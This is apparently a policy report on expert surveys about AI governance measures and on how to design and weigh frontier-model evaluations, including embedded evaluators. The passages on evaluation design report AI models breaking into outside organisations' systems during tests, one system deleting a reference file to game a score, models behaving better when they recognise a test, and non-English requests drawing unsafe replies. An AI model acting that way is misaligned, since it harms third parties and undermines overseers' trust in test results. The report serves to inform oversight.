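Support for outside audits was 98% in a 2023 survey and between 62% and 87% in a later one, but this does not necessarily mean that support fell, because the surveys asked different questions. Schuett and colleagues asked what labs *should* do, while Uuk and colleagues asked what *would reduce* a particular risk. Someone can consider audits a sensible precaution and still doubt that they do much to protect elections. Uuk and colleagues also caution that their survey largely left out costs, so an expert who calls a measure effective may not want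 governments to adopt it.

#### The criteria behind the choices

Many experts explained their ten choices by saying they valued external scrutiny, because people inside a company may overlook risks. This is close to the independence criterion in the ministry's example, but it is a nearly circular reason for choosing an outside audit, which is itself a form of external scrutiny. In more informative comments about audits themselves, experts wrote that outsiders could catch problems before release and bring an independent view, but that many risks still lacked standard tests. Several doubted that governments knew enough about AI to do the auditing.

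Some experts emphasised prevention, meaning that a measure should act before a risk can escalate. This favours risk assessments before release and counts against bug bounties, which reward people for finding faults in a model already in use. But several experts pointed out that nobody can foresee every risk before release, and some also wanted monitoring afterwards.

Transparency was another common reason. Experts compared incident reporting with the system in aviation, and several wanted companies to report near misses as well as actual harm. One warned of information overload. A related measure would have companies tell a regulator how they make high-stakes decisions. Many experts were unsure what the regulator would do with that information, so they seem to have valued transparency as a means to an end.

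Many experts picked measures they thought were practical for companies to carry out. Others preferred anything that would slow the arrival of powerful AI capabilities in society. An earlier list of 37 measures included a commitment not to release models far more capable than existing ones, but the final list of 27 did not, so these experts had to express their preference through measures such as releasing models in stages. In the 2023 survey, more respondents opposed that commitment than any other practice (16.2%), although more supported it than opposed it.

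In comments on individual measures, experts also repeatedly considered whether the harm was concrete or diffuse. A filter can look for malware or the genome of a virus, but a message that damages democracy is much harder to define. Safety drills suit a sudden cyberattack better than a slow build-up of bias. Experts supported data curation, which removes harmful material from a model's training data, most clearly as a remedy for discrimination. Differences like these may explain why agreement on filtering ranged from 51% to 84%. If the researchers had asked only about AI risk in general, each expert would have had to average over very different cases.

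Experts also asked whether a measure would stop a determined attacker. Training a model to refuse harmful requests may deter novices, they wrote, but skilled users can get around it. If a company releases a model in stages, someone planning serious misuse can wait for the last stage. Other comments concerned side effects, such as compliance costs that large companies can bear more easily than small ones. An expert could have such an objection and still rate the measure as highly effective, because the rating covered only how much the measure would reduce risk.

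Uuk and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to help find patterns in the experts' comments and shorten the summaries, which they then checked. They attribute most reasons to "several" or "multiple" experts and give no counts, so readers can't tell whether external scrutiny mattered to more experts than practicality did, or how much weight anyone gave to either.

### A competent regulator, by assumption

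Uuk and colleagues told the experts to assume that each measure would be "legally required, well-executed, and overseen by a competent regulator". This keeps their answers comparable, but the ratings therefore describe what a measure could achieve under good conditions. Uuk and colleagues accept that they may have overestimated the practical effect of some measures as a result.

The assumption of good enforcement may also have changed the order of the measures, because some need a strong regulator more than others. A company has its own reasons to protect its models from theft, but a regulator may have to force it to accept an audit it doesn't want. So an expert who assumes good enforcement will probably raise her rating of audits more than her rating of information security.

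For example, Expert 1 on the ministry's panel puts embedded evaluators 21 points ahead of the developer's own testing, and the whole lead comes from independence. Suppose the ministry tells her to assume that a competent regulator will keep the company's testers as free from pressure as embedded outsiders. On the original scale, the developer's own testing then scores 70 on independence instead of 0, which raises its total from 50 to 71 and ties the two designs. Expert 1 has kept the same weights, but the ministry has told her to ignore the problem that made independence important.

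Many of the real experts did not keep to the assumption that companies would carry out the measures well when they wrote their comments. They worried that risk assessments would turn into "security theatre", that outside evaluators would become "rubber stamps", and that competition would keep companies from halting development after crossing a risk limit. An expert can consistently rate an assessment as effective if done well and warn that a company may not do it well. But some experts may have let these doubts lower their ratings, and nobody can tell which ones. The researchers could have found out by asking for a second rating without the assumption.

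### Technically feasible, but with doubts

Experts could mark a measure as "not feasible" instead of rating it, but few did. The measures most often marked this way were know-your-customer checks (9% of experts), which establish who is using a powerful model; techniques for making a model unlearn dangerous knowledge (8%); and safety cases (7%), in which a company explains to a regulator why its system is safe.

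The experts sound less confident in their comments. Of the 76 experts, 24 commented on feasibility, and many expressed doubts. They questioned whether anyone can forecast a model's abilities before training it, and described unlearning as a young technique that might be reversible.

The two results are compatible because they come from different questions. Uuk and colleagues defined "not feasible" narrowly, to mean that scientific or technical understanding was not yet mature enough for robust use, which left out cost, politics and the willingness of companies. Experts could also give only one answer for each risk, so an expert who found unlearning promising but immature had to choose between judging its effect and flagging her doubt. In a comment, she could do both. Commenting was optional, and the 24 experts who commented may have done so because they had problems to report.

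The figures suggest that few experts considered any of the measures technically infeasible in 2024. Uuk and colleagues go further, writing that an overwhelming majority thought all the measures technically feasible. But an expert who doesn't object to a measure hasn't necessarily endorsed it, especially with 108 ratings to complete.

### Ratings of one measure and choices of ten

Some measures changed rank between the two tasks. A ban on high-stakes applications ranked higher in the combinations of ten than in the single ratings, while access for vetted outside researchers and restrictions on fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) ranked lower. Uuk and colleagues suggest that the ban may work better alongside other measures, and that some other measures may add less in combination. But they warn that, in such a complex survey, the changes may only reflect inconsistent answers.

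Even a consistent expert could have ranked the measures differently in the two tasks. In the single ratings, she said whether a measure would effectively reduce a risk, but not by how much. She could strongly agree that audits and bug bounties would both be effective while believing that audits prevent ten times as much harm. When she chose a package of only ten measures, she had to compare them with each other. She also had to consider all four risks together. She could reasonably leave out a measure that duplicated another in her package, such as researcher access if auditors would examine the same things.

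An earlier workshop gives some support to this distinction between agreement and size of effect. Uuk and colleagues asked 15 people there how effective each of the 37 original measures would be, and no measure received a rating of "extremely effective" from a majority.

The changes in rank may therefore reflect good reasons, mistakes, or differences between how people rate and how they choose. To find out which, a researcher would have to show each expert her two answers and ask why they differ.

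### What European experts want and what they expect

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila et al., 2025) reports a Policy Delphi on European AI governance, run between April and June 2024. Of the 29 experts, 22 answered the first round and 19 the second, including 12 who answered both. Most were academics, think-tank or NGO staff, or European policymakers, and only three worked in industry. Nearly every question had space for reasons, so the study could bring out opposing ones. It can't show whether hearing those reasons changed anyone's mind, because the researchers did not show the panel a full summary of the first round and let newcomers join the second.

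In the first round, the experts rated possible developments for desirability and probability, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings for six of these developments.

| Possible development | Desirability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Robust global AI governance by the end of the decade | 4.38 | 2.91 |
| New ways for citizens to take part in EU AI governance | 4.14 | 2.82 |
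| Public digital infrastructure and open-source systems at the core of the EU's approach | 3.95 | 3.09 |
| A powerful European AI Office within five years | 3.91 | 3.23 |
| An AI Act whose risk-based approach stands the test of time | 3.70 | 3.10 |
| Severe restrictions on ever larger models for safety reasons | 3.33 | 2.68 |

Ojanen and colleagues call this a "desirability-probability gap" and conclude that experts see the most desirable policies as among the least feasible. People can want something without expecting it, so the two columns are consistent.

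The pattern is also weaker than that conclusion suggests. The two most desired items, global governance and citizen participation, have the widest gaps, but the least desired of the six, severe restrictions on large models, is also the least expected. Overall, experts were more undecided than pessimistic. When asked about robust global governance, 37% called it unlikely, 36% were neutral and 28% called it likely.

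An institution may have a low probability even if it is feasible, because nobody in power wants it. The panel's comments mention both practical difficulties, such as the slowness of democratic lawmaking, and political ones, such as the perception of an international AI race.

This difference matters for governments because their own decisions affect what is probable. Suppose the ministry's experts give embedded evaluators a low rating because they doubt that the ministry will insist on them. If the ministry then drops the idea, it will have acted on a forecast of its own behaviour. It would do better to ask the experts whether the design is desirable and whether it could work, and to ask about likelihood only where the outcome depends on others, such as foreign governments.

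In the first round, 86% of respondents thought robust global governance desirable, in answer to a question that gave the United Nations as an example of how it might come about. In the second round, the panel rated the UN system the least important of five forums for cooperation, with an average of 2.79 out of 5. These answers also seem to conflict, but an expert could easily want global rules and doubt, as this panel did, that the UN would be fast or effective enough to produce them.

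### Did the experts value citizen participation?

In their comments, several experts stressed the importance of citizen participation, but the panel ranked it last of five aspects of AI governance, behind transparent and fair systems, access to computing power and data, the safety of advanced models, and action against concentrated power. Ojanen and colleagues suggest that experts put technical regulation first when they have to choose, perhaps because they doubt participation is feasible.

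The ranking was too close to support much of an explanation. The researchers added up the ranks from 21 experts, so a lower total meant greater importance. Participation had 66 and the other four had between 59 and 64. Random rankings would have given each about 63. If one expert who ranked action against concentrated power just above participation had swapped them, the two would have tied for last place. Some experts also complained that the ranking questions were difficult and that they considered many of the items equally important. The second round had no ranking questions.

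Another question in the same round gave a very different result. Experts chose and ranked up to three important gaps in the EU's approach to AI regulation from a list of ten. The lack of ways for citizens to take part scored second, just behind the concentration of power in large American companies. This fits the earlier ranking reasonably well, since the most neglected part of a system need not be the most important. But it counts against the idea that experts give participation low priority whenever they have to choose.

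An expert could value citizen participation and still rank it low, as one comment shows. The expert wrote that participation is important, but that defining the mechanisms it would feed into is even more important. This reason is about which step should come first, so the same expert might have ranked participation higher if the government had already set up those mechanisms.

### Why experts distrust self-regulation

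In the second round, 80% of the panel disagreed that EU policy should continue to rely on industry self-regulation. One expert argued that competition makes self-regulation unsuitable, and that model providers in the United Kingdom had broken a commitment to give early access for testing. The first argument could apply wherever companies compete, while the second concerns what particular companies did in 2024. A government could check that second claim, and later conduct might overturn it.

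The statement named standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice as the forms of self-regulation. The panel also rated cooperation on standards as the most important of the five international forums (3.63 out of 5). The two answers can be compatible, because an expert can value standards without wanting to rely on industry to regulate itself through them. Since the statement combined three instruments, it is unclear which of them the 80% had in mind.

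Only one person from industry answered this round, so the result may partly reflect who was on the panel. A survey with very different participants had a similar result. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 120 machine-learning researchers and 400 registered voters in the United States who should manage the risks of advanced AI. More than half of each group preferred international treaties and organisations, and only about 15% of the researchers chose technology companies. The survey invited 8,000 researchers, so those who replied may be unusual. Gruetzemacher and colleagues guess that both groups recognised the flawed incentives of companies and governments.

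An earlier European panel was less keen on regulation. In *Delphi Study Report*, Santiago, Stahl and colleagues (2020) first asked experts open-ended questions about ethical problems in AI and possible remedies. Regulation was the remedy they discussed most. In the second round, the experts rated a list of measures on three criteria. Regulatory measures scored lowest, and none reached the top fifteen. These results don't necessarily conflict, because people may mention a remedy that comes readily to mind and then find that it does poorly on particular criteria.

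In the third round, the experts chose three priorities for immediate action: systematic methods for testing AI systems, guidelines and toolkits for developers, and dialogue with stakeholders. In their explanations, they wrote about public awareness, transparency and the need to clarify requirements, but did not explicitly mention accountability or the prevention of harm. Differences between the 2020 and 2024 results are weak evidence that experts changed their minds, because the experts, options and questions all differed. The project behind the 2020 study later recommended stronger EU regulation, based on its other research.

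If companies can't regulate themselves, someone else has to enforce the rules. Ojanen and colleagues asked experts what would keep EU regulation flexible as AI changes. The panel gave its highest rating to adequate resources for national authorities and the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees general-purpose models. Some 84% called such resources important. Lower-rated options included a technology-neutral definition of AI and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision. Yet the experts leaned only slightly towards expecting a powerful AI Office within five years (3.23 out of 5). In the same year, Uuk and colleagues asked their experts to assume a competent regulator, so the high ratings in their survey depend on a condition that Ojanen's panel considered important but was unsure would be met.

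### How far the answers still hold

Most of these answers date from 2024. The survey by Uuk and colleagues covered models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and developers have since released far more capable ones. Newer surveys can extend the findings only if they ask comparable questions. The 2026 Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, for instance, did not compare governance measures.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, published in July 2026, reports predictions from more than 350 people with expertise in foreign policy and related fields. Over 80% predicted that the coherence of AI governance in 2035 would be below 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average prediction was 32. These results are broadly in line with the European panel's modest expectations of global governance. The survey asked only what would happen, so it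 can't show whether the gap between desirability and probability has persisted.

The reasons behind the predictions are also uncertain. For example, 43% of respondents expected a binding international treaty to concentrate AI capabilities in fewer hands. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests they may have been thinking of Cold War arms control, but this is again the researchers' explanation.

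Reasons based on incentives have probably held up best. One of the experts' main arguments for external scrutiny was that companies have an interest in releasing their models, and companies still have that interest. The flaw METR found in Anthropic's monitoring in 2026 also supports the claim that outsiders can catch what insiders miss, although it is only one case. Reasons based on the state of the science need checking before reuse, because an expert who objected in 2024 that there were no standard tests for a risk, or that unlearning was too easy to undo, might say something different after two more years of research.

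If anything, there is now more reason to doubt European enforcement. Ojanen and colleagues warn that the Digital Omnibus, a simplification package the European Commission proposed in 2025, could remove some of the tools authorities need to enforce the AI Act. In July 2026 the National Law Review reported that the package's AI provisions had entered into force, postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

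The options have also changed since the survey by Uuk and colleagues. None of its 27 measures placed independent evaluators inside a company, as Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to do. At least one expert suggested a similar measure, embedding monitors or regulators within AI companies, but the others had no chance to rate it. The ministry can get some idea of what they might think from the reasons they gave. Experts who wanted outsiders to have deeper access to models would have reason to prefer embedded evaluators to an outside audit. Those who chose audits for their independence might not, and the ministry would have to ask them whether evaluators who work in the developer's offices are independent enough.

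## Reasons experts give for AI evaluation designs

The designer of an evaluation chooses what to test, who does the testing, what access the testers get, how closely the test resembles real use, and what to publish. The ministry's three designs specify only who does the testing and part of the access. Its embedded evaluators might examine only the model, or also the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. They might publish a detailed report, a summary, only a statement that a review took place, or nothing, the four options Charnock and colleagues list for public disclosure. Two experts who both rank embedded evaluators first could therefore have very different arrangements in mind.

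No published study seems to have asked experts to rank whole evaluation designs and explain their rankings. The 2024 survey in which most of 76 experts backed outside audits treated an audit as a single measure, and another survey covered research priorities instead. The available reasons come from one small set of interviews, papers that argue for a position, and companies and evaluators with something to gain. These sources show which arguments experts make, but not how common each argument is or how much weight experts give it.

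### What evaluators told the Audit Cards researchers

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard form on which evaluators would report the circumstances of a test along with its results. To refine the form, they interviewed ten experts for about half an hour each and analysed eight of the interviews. At least four of the eight worked for outside evaluators, one for an AI lab and one for a government.

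The researchers asked everyone which part of an evaluation, if done or reported badly, would make them doubt its quality. This is a good way to elicit criteria because experts can often name a fatal flaw more easily than they can list everything they value. The researchers also planned to ask people who oversee evaluations how easily they could deliberately mislead readers about the results, and people who use evaluations how much their trust depends on who paid for the evaluation. The paper reports general themes and doesn't tabulate the answers, so readers can't tell which flaw worried the most people.

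The themes still reveal some criteria, including time and the evaluator's competence. Three interviewees said people currently judge competence informally, by reputation and impressions of past work. On time, three interviewees described a conflict between careful testing and the commercial pressure to release a model quickly, and four saw a need for agreed time frames. A short test scores better on the ministry's speed criterion, but these experts might see it as a warning sign. One analysis can include both views if a longer test scores worse on speed and better on finding danger. However, an analyst who heard only "time matters" could easily record the wrong view.

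Two interviewees said that policymakers have little time or technical background and read evaluation reports only at a high level. A technically excellent test may therefore be of little use to them.

The six features on the form came mainly from 25 earlier papers. Staufer and colleagues scored how strongly each paper recommended reporting each feature. They then scored how thoroughly 20 evaluation reports published from 2023 to 2025 covered each feature, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive).

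| Feature to report | Papers that made it a central argument (of 25) | Average thoroughness in 20 reports (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Who the evaluators are | 13 | 0.75 |
| What they evaluate | 15 | 1.25 |
| How they evaluate it | 17 | 1.15 |
| Their access and resources | 10 | 0.35 |
| Integrity: how the evaluators were chosen and paid | 8 | 0.15 |
| Review of the work and communication of results | 11 | 1.10 |

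Integrity comes last in both columns, but experts may still consider it important. Several of the 25 papers are about designing good benchmarks and had little reason to discuss who pays the testers. The lack of detail is more worrying in the reports. Only three of the 20 gave any detail about selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and even those mostly described the people whose performance was compared with the model's. An interviewee at an AI lab offered two innocent explanations for missing details about evaluators, namely lack of time and a belief that the technical details are enough. Still, readers could rarely have judged independence from the reports.

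### The criteria of Pattern Labs

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons that concern the test itself. All four authors worked at Pattern Labs, a company that designs safety evaluations. It is a position paper based on their own practice and earlier publications, with examples from cybersecurity. They did not survey anyone, and they leave experimental validation of their advice to future work.

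They want a single evaluation to have six properties:

- *Realism*: the task resembles something that an attacker would actually have to do.
- *Novelty*: the model has not met the test in its training data.
- *Known difficulty*: a reader can tell how passing the test relates to the level at which an ability becomes dangerous.
- *Clear subject*: the designer states exactly which skill or knowledge the test covers.
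- *Rich results*: the test records partial progress as well as success or failure.
- *Suitable scoring*: the score fits the decision that depends on it.

Each property is meant to prevent a mistake that someone has already made. In one debugging task, a system had to reproduce the contents of a reference file. It deleted the file, submitted nothing and earned a nearly perfect score, which showed that the designers had misjudged how hard the test was to pass. In another test, a model wrote out a command and its correct result before running anything, evidently because it had seen the answer in training.

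The criterion for scoring a test can depend on the test's purpose. A model that completes 90% of a cyberattack and fails at the last step scores zero on a pass-or-fail test. That score may be right if the worry is a model acting alone, but it is a bad one if the worry is a model helping a human attacker who could complete the last step. Experts may therefore disagree about scoring because they are worried about different threats.

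Gekker and colleagues add four more properties for a whole set of evaluations. The set should cover the variations that might matter, include deliberately chosen levels of difficulty, and produce a score that the intended user can understand. Its tests should also overlap, so that one lucky pass or unlucky failure doesn't decide the result. They advise designers to start with the decision the evaluations will inform, work out which threats and abilities are relevant to it, and agree on a danger threshold before anyone sees the results. Disagreements about the threshold are much harder to settle afterwards, because everyone knows which thresholds would let the model pass.

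This list and the Audit Cards form have little in common. Who pays the evaluators hardly matters for the list, and only one heading on the form concerns the details of the test. An expert asked "What makes a good evaluation?" might talk only about the test or only about the testers, and that wouldn't show that she thinks the other is unimportant. The ministry should ask about the two separately.

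### Realism against containment

Suppose the ministry wants to know whether the developer's model could help someone attack a power station's computers. The designer must decide whether the model may use the internet during the test.

Real attackers have internet access, as Gekker and colleagues point out, so a model tested without it may look less dangerous than it is. An artificial setting might also let the model recognise that it is in a test, and it may then behave better than it would elsewhere. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this recognition, called *evaluation awareness*, as one of three main limits on late outside testing. However, a model with internet access can look up known weaknesses, so the test no longer shows whether it could discover new ones.

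Experts favour containment because a test can harm people who never agreed to take part in it. Until 2026, designers could treat such harm as fairly unlikely. In July that year, OpenAI's internal models compromised production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during internal testing. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations in cybersecurity evaluations, and in August one of Meta's models was reported to have done something similar. Charnock and colleagues, who list these incidents, quote OpenAI as saying that it "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". A company racing its competitors has little to gain from exaggerating its delays, although OpenAI did have an interest in appearing to take the matter seriously.

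These events have made containment a stronger reason, but they don't settle how much realism to give up for it. Anthropic's test environments were already supposed to be sealed off, so the lesson may be that designers should have someone independent check that they are, which wouldn't make the tests less realistic. A simulated internet would offer some containment and some realism, but designers would have to build it and could never be sure that it resembled the real one closely enough. A defender of realistic testing could also fairly reply that these models turned out to have abilities that a ministry would very much want a test to find.

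Some experts will reject any design without containment because they think no gain in knowledge could justify breaking into a stranger's systems. To find out whether Expert 1 is one of them, the analyst can ask whether she would allow internet access if every reachable target had consented. If she says yes, her concern is harm to outsiders. If she says no, she may doubt that anyone can guarantee that every target has consented. The ministry's current criteria cover neither reason, so it would have to add a criterion or require the same containment of all three designs.

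### Independence against inside knowledge

The commitments to embedded evaluators rest on the claim that outside evaluators need to know what a company's own staff know. The Decoder reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in June 2026 for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, with a government agency able to block dangerous models. In September he committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators without waiting for a law, saying they are key to verifying whether developers follow their stated safety practices. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised evaluators employee-like access too.

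Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the company's reasons at more length. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant to safety. It therefore wants evaluators to see the information and publish their conclusions, which should narrow the gap between their understanding and the company's. It asks that evaluators have expertise in testing frontier models and be independent, which rules out owning shares in the company or depending on it. These reasons are sensible, but they are also the ones a company would choose to give in public, and Anthropic benefits if people trust evaluators it has picked. The statement is therefore better evidence of the criteria Anthropic is willing to defend than of all its motives.

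The two requirements can conflict when the ministry decides whether an evaluator may do other business with the developer. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. The two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess.

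The best argument for allowing such ties is the shortage of people. Charnock and colleagues note that few organisations are qualified for this work, and a large firm that already uses a developer's models can supply staff who know something about them. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers access much like that of employees. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs responded in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, and points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. His firm works in AI security and might gain from a larger market for audits, but his argument relies on staff numbers that anyone can check.

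The argument against such ties is that an evaluator who might lose a valuable contract has a reason to soften a finding, and that readers can reasonably suspect this even when it hasn't happened. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between industry and audit jobs. They also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and urgent work on making auditors less dependent on the companies that pay them. Many of these researchers work for evaluation organisations, and the evaluators behind the open letter may compete with Accenture for the same work. Those interests are a reason to examine the argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong.

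Evaluators who are financially independent of a developer may still share its blind spots if they share its background. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, compares AI testing with academic cryptography, which for years concentrated on the mathematics of security. A 1993 study of cash machine fraud then found that almost all of it came from faulty implementation and human procedure, which the mathematicians hadn't been studying. Gaikwad argues that AI evaluators likewise need colleagues from other settings to notice harms missing from the developer's list.

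He supports this with a small experiment. He gave an open model with 8 billion parameters 75 harmful requests in English, and the same requests in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe responses in English and 35 out of 375 in the other languages. Some of the 35 may be errors, because a machine translated the requests and another model judged the responses. The experiment also tested languages rather than evaluators. It does show that an English-only test could have found no unsafe responses from this model.

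This argument bears on one of the ministry's scores, the 0 that Expert 1 gave the outside audit on finding danger. She gave it 0 because an auditor outside the building wouldn't know where to look. Her reason fits the flaw METR found in Anthropic's monitoring, but it fits less well if the danger is a type of harm that nobody in the building has thought of. An expert persuaded by Gaikwad could keep Expert 1's weights and dispute this score. On the original scale, the audit would need 58 on finding danger to tie with embedded evaluators, almost as high as the 60 that the developer's own testing gets. The ministry could avoid part of the dispute by embedding people with varied backgrounds.

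### Deep access against confidentiality

The next choice is how much access to give the evaluators. They could test only the finished model through an external interface, or they could also examine earlier versions, internal records and how staff use the model.

Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organisation, argues that testing only the finished model misses too much. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and many depend as much on the controls around the model as on the model itself. Apollo says final testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. Apollo stood to gain from this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the incident did happen during internal testing, so a later test could not have prevented it.

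Deeper access also lets auditors rely less on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, while at the highest they could rule out significant deception by the company. They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers and say that the top two are not yet feasible. An expert who asks for "full access" may therefore want more certainty than any current design can provide.

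Anthropic's reasons for confidentiality are that some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power or training, is commercially sensitive. Charnock and colleagues add that on-site evaluators learn things nobody meant to show them, for example by overhearing a conversation or noticing how engineers approach a problem, and that this knowledge can't be redacted.

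Other industries have ways to limit the risk that outsiders leak confidential information. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-owned devices, supervised work, screening of any material that leaves the building, and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners, for instance, must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. Charnock and colleagues argue that, with strict enough rules, an evaluator could in some respects pose less risk than an employee, who may be free to move directly to a rival.

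Deep access and security are sometimes reasons to choose the same design. Remote evaluators may need credentials sent over the internet, which a thief could perhaps use to steal the model. An expert worried about theft therefore has a reason to prefer on-site evaluators to an outside audit with equally deep remote access. Another expert, worried that competitors might learn the company's methods, may prefer the audit, though both would write "confidentiality" in a comment box.

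A developer may also want secrecy to avoid embarrassment or legal trouble. Charnock and colleagues say developers will largely have to bear this risk, because the assessment is meant to find such problems. The analyst can separate the motives by asking, "Would you still withhold this if no attacker or competitor could learn it?"

Companies can end up giving evaluators less access than they promised. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. He writes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord on outside evaluation and didn't mention the earlier pledge. He hopes the pilot will lead to something stronger. Apollo Research's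 *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) names two further conditions: enough resources and real influence on development decisions.

### Publication against leaked tests and hazardous detail

Publishing an evaluation can mean releasing the test questions or releasing the findings, and the reasons differ.

If the questions are public, other researchers can repeat the test and spot bad items, such as cybersecurity challenges that really measure general programming. But future models may then train on the answers, and the test will measure memory. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) publish their standards for judging AI systems and their validation methods, but keep their test sets secret so that companies can't tune their models to the questions. Most of the authors work for Forum AI, which builds these evaluations, and secrecy also protects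 its product from imitators. The researchers aim to keep 65% of the questions the same between rounds, to compare results over time, and replace the rest as the subject changes.

When a benchmark's questions are secret, outsiders have to trust questions they can't see. Gaikwad wants every benchmark to declare which languages, jurisdictions and uses it covers and which it leaves out. This would help a little, and designers could do it without revealing any questions. A regulator could also inspect the secret questions on the public's behalf. An expert who opposes secrecy because she is concerned about quality control might accept that, but one who thinks the public is entitled to check for itself might not.

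Publishing a detailed account of a broken safeguard could help someone exploit it. Brundage and colleagues would therefore give the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. However, a company might withhold a merely embarrassing finding by calling it dangerous.

Anthropic's agreement with METR tries to address this. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's publications. It can ask for deletions only in narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may tell readers what kind of material was removed and whether it thinks the deletion was justified.

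Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access need the company's permission to publish, while those at the two higher levels don't. One might expect the opposite if these limits were meant only to protect secrets, since evaluators with the least access have the least to reveal. The restriction may be justified for SecureBio, one of the lowest-level evaluators, because it works on biological risks, where even a narrow finding could be hazardous. But an expert who supports outside testing because outsiders will report what employees keep quiet would have reason to accept METR's terms and question SecureBio's.

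## From reasons to weighted criteria

By now the ministry has comments and interview notes, but the additive rule requires a short list of criteria that don't overlap, with a weight for each. An analyst has to build that list from remarks that experts phrased in their own ways, and then ask the experts for weights, which many of them have never had to think about.

### Sorting comments with a codebook

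Researchers call the sorting *coding*. The analyst attaches one or more labels, or codes, to each comment, following a *codebook* that defines each code and lists rules for using it. The code "independence" might apply when an expert mentions the testers' freedom from the developer in pay, access or publication, but not when an expert says only that outsiders bring fresh eyes, because that remark is about finding danger. Under this rule, Expert 1's complaint about companies marking their own homework counts as independence.

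Only criteria receive weights, so the analyst should code facts and conditions separately from criteria. Facts help the ministry score the options, and conditions belong with the assumptions in the question.

Coding can condense a large body of text considerably. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of principles that two earlier researchers drew from 84 documents on AI ethics. They grouped 63 codes under 11 principles. Non-maleficence (the duty to do no harm), for example, included security, safety, precaution and prevention, among others. Eleven principles are easier to weigh than 63 codes, but the merged codes may reflect different concerns, such as theft for "security" and untested models for "precaution". The ministry's analyst should keep the original wording beside each code so that she can undo a bad merger.

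Counts of codes are a poor substitute for weights because they measure how many people raised a criterion, not what those people would give up for it. Among the 84 documents, transparency was the most common principle and privacy the fifth. When Carroll and colleagues had 829 people in four countries choose between AI systems, privacy was among the three principles they favoured most. The comparison is loose because the documents and the choices came from different people, but a ministry that had used the counts as weights would have misjudged what those 829 people wanted.

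### Measuring agreement between coders

One person's coding may reflect her own reading habits, so a second coder should code the same comments without seeing the first coder's labels. For example, the two coders might each read 40 comments and decide whether each one mentions independence.

| | Coder B: independence | Coder B: not independence |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: independence | 16 | 4 |
| Coder A: not independence | 4 | 16 |

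They agree on 32 of the 40 comments, or 80%. That sounds good, but each coder used the label for half of the comments, so two people flipping coins would have agreed about half the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of comments on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses the label. By chance, both would apply the label to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the comments and both would withhold it from another 0.25, so pₑ is 0.5. Kappa is then (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Many researchers want at least 0.6 or 0.7, although these thresholds are only conventions.

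Now suppose the same coders look for mentions of trade secrets. Both see the subject in 2 comments, each sees it in 4 that the other does not, and neither sees it in the remaining 30. They again agree on 80% of the comments. But each used the label for only 15% of them, so chance agreement is (0.15 × 0.15) + (0.85 × 0.85) = 0.745, and kappa drops to about 0.22. The low figure seems fair, because the coders agreed on only two of the ten comments in which either saw the subject.

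The coders should then discuss their disagreements. They may discover that Coder A labelled every remark about fresh eyes as "independence", and a clearer rule in the codebook would then fix most of the problem. They should test the new rule on comments they haven't discussed, since they now know each other's answers on the old ones. Even a kappa of 1 wouldn't prove that they understood the experts, because two coders can share a misreading. When a comment could change the list of criteria, the analyst can ask the expert what she meant.

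### Means, ends and overlaps

Suppose the finished codes include finding danger, independence, speed and access to internal systems. Even if several experts stressed access, most of them probably want it because it helps testers find danger. The scores for finding danger already reflect that benefit, so making access a fourth criterion would count it twice.

Adding access as a criterion anyway would distort the totals, because the audit would lose points twice for the same weakness. The developer's own testing and the embedded evaluators would both score 100 on access, and the audit would score 0. If access had a weight of 0.2 and Expert 1's other weights shrank in proportion, the audit's total would fall from 42 points to 34, and the total for the developer's own testing would rise from 50 to 60.

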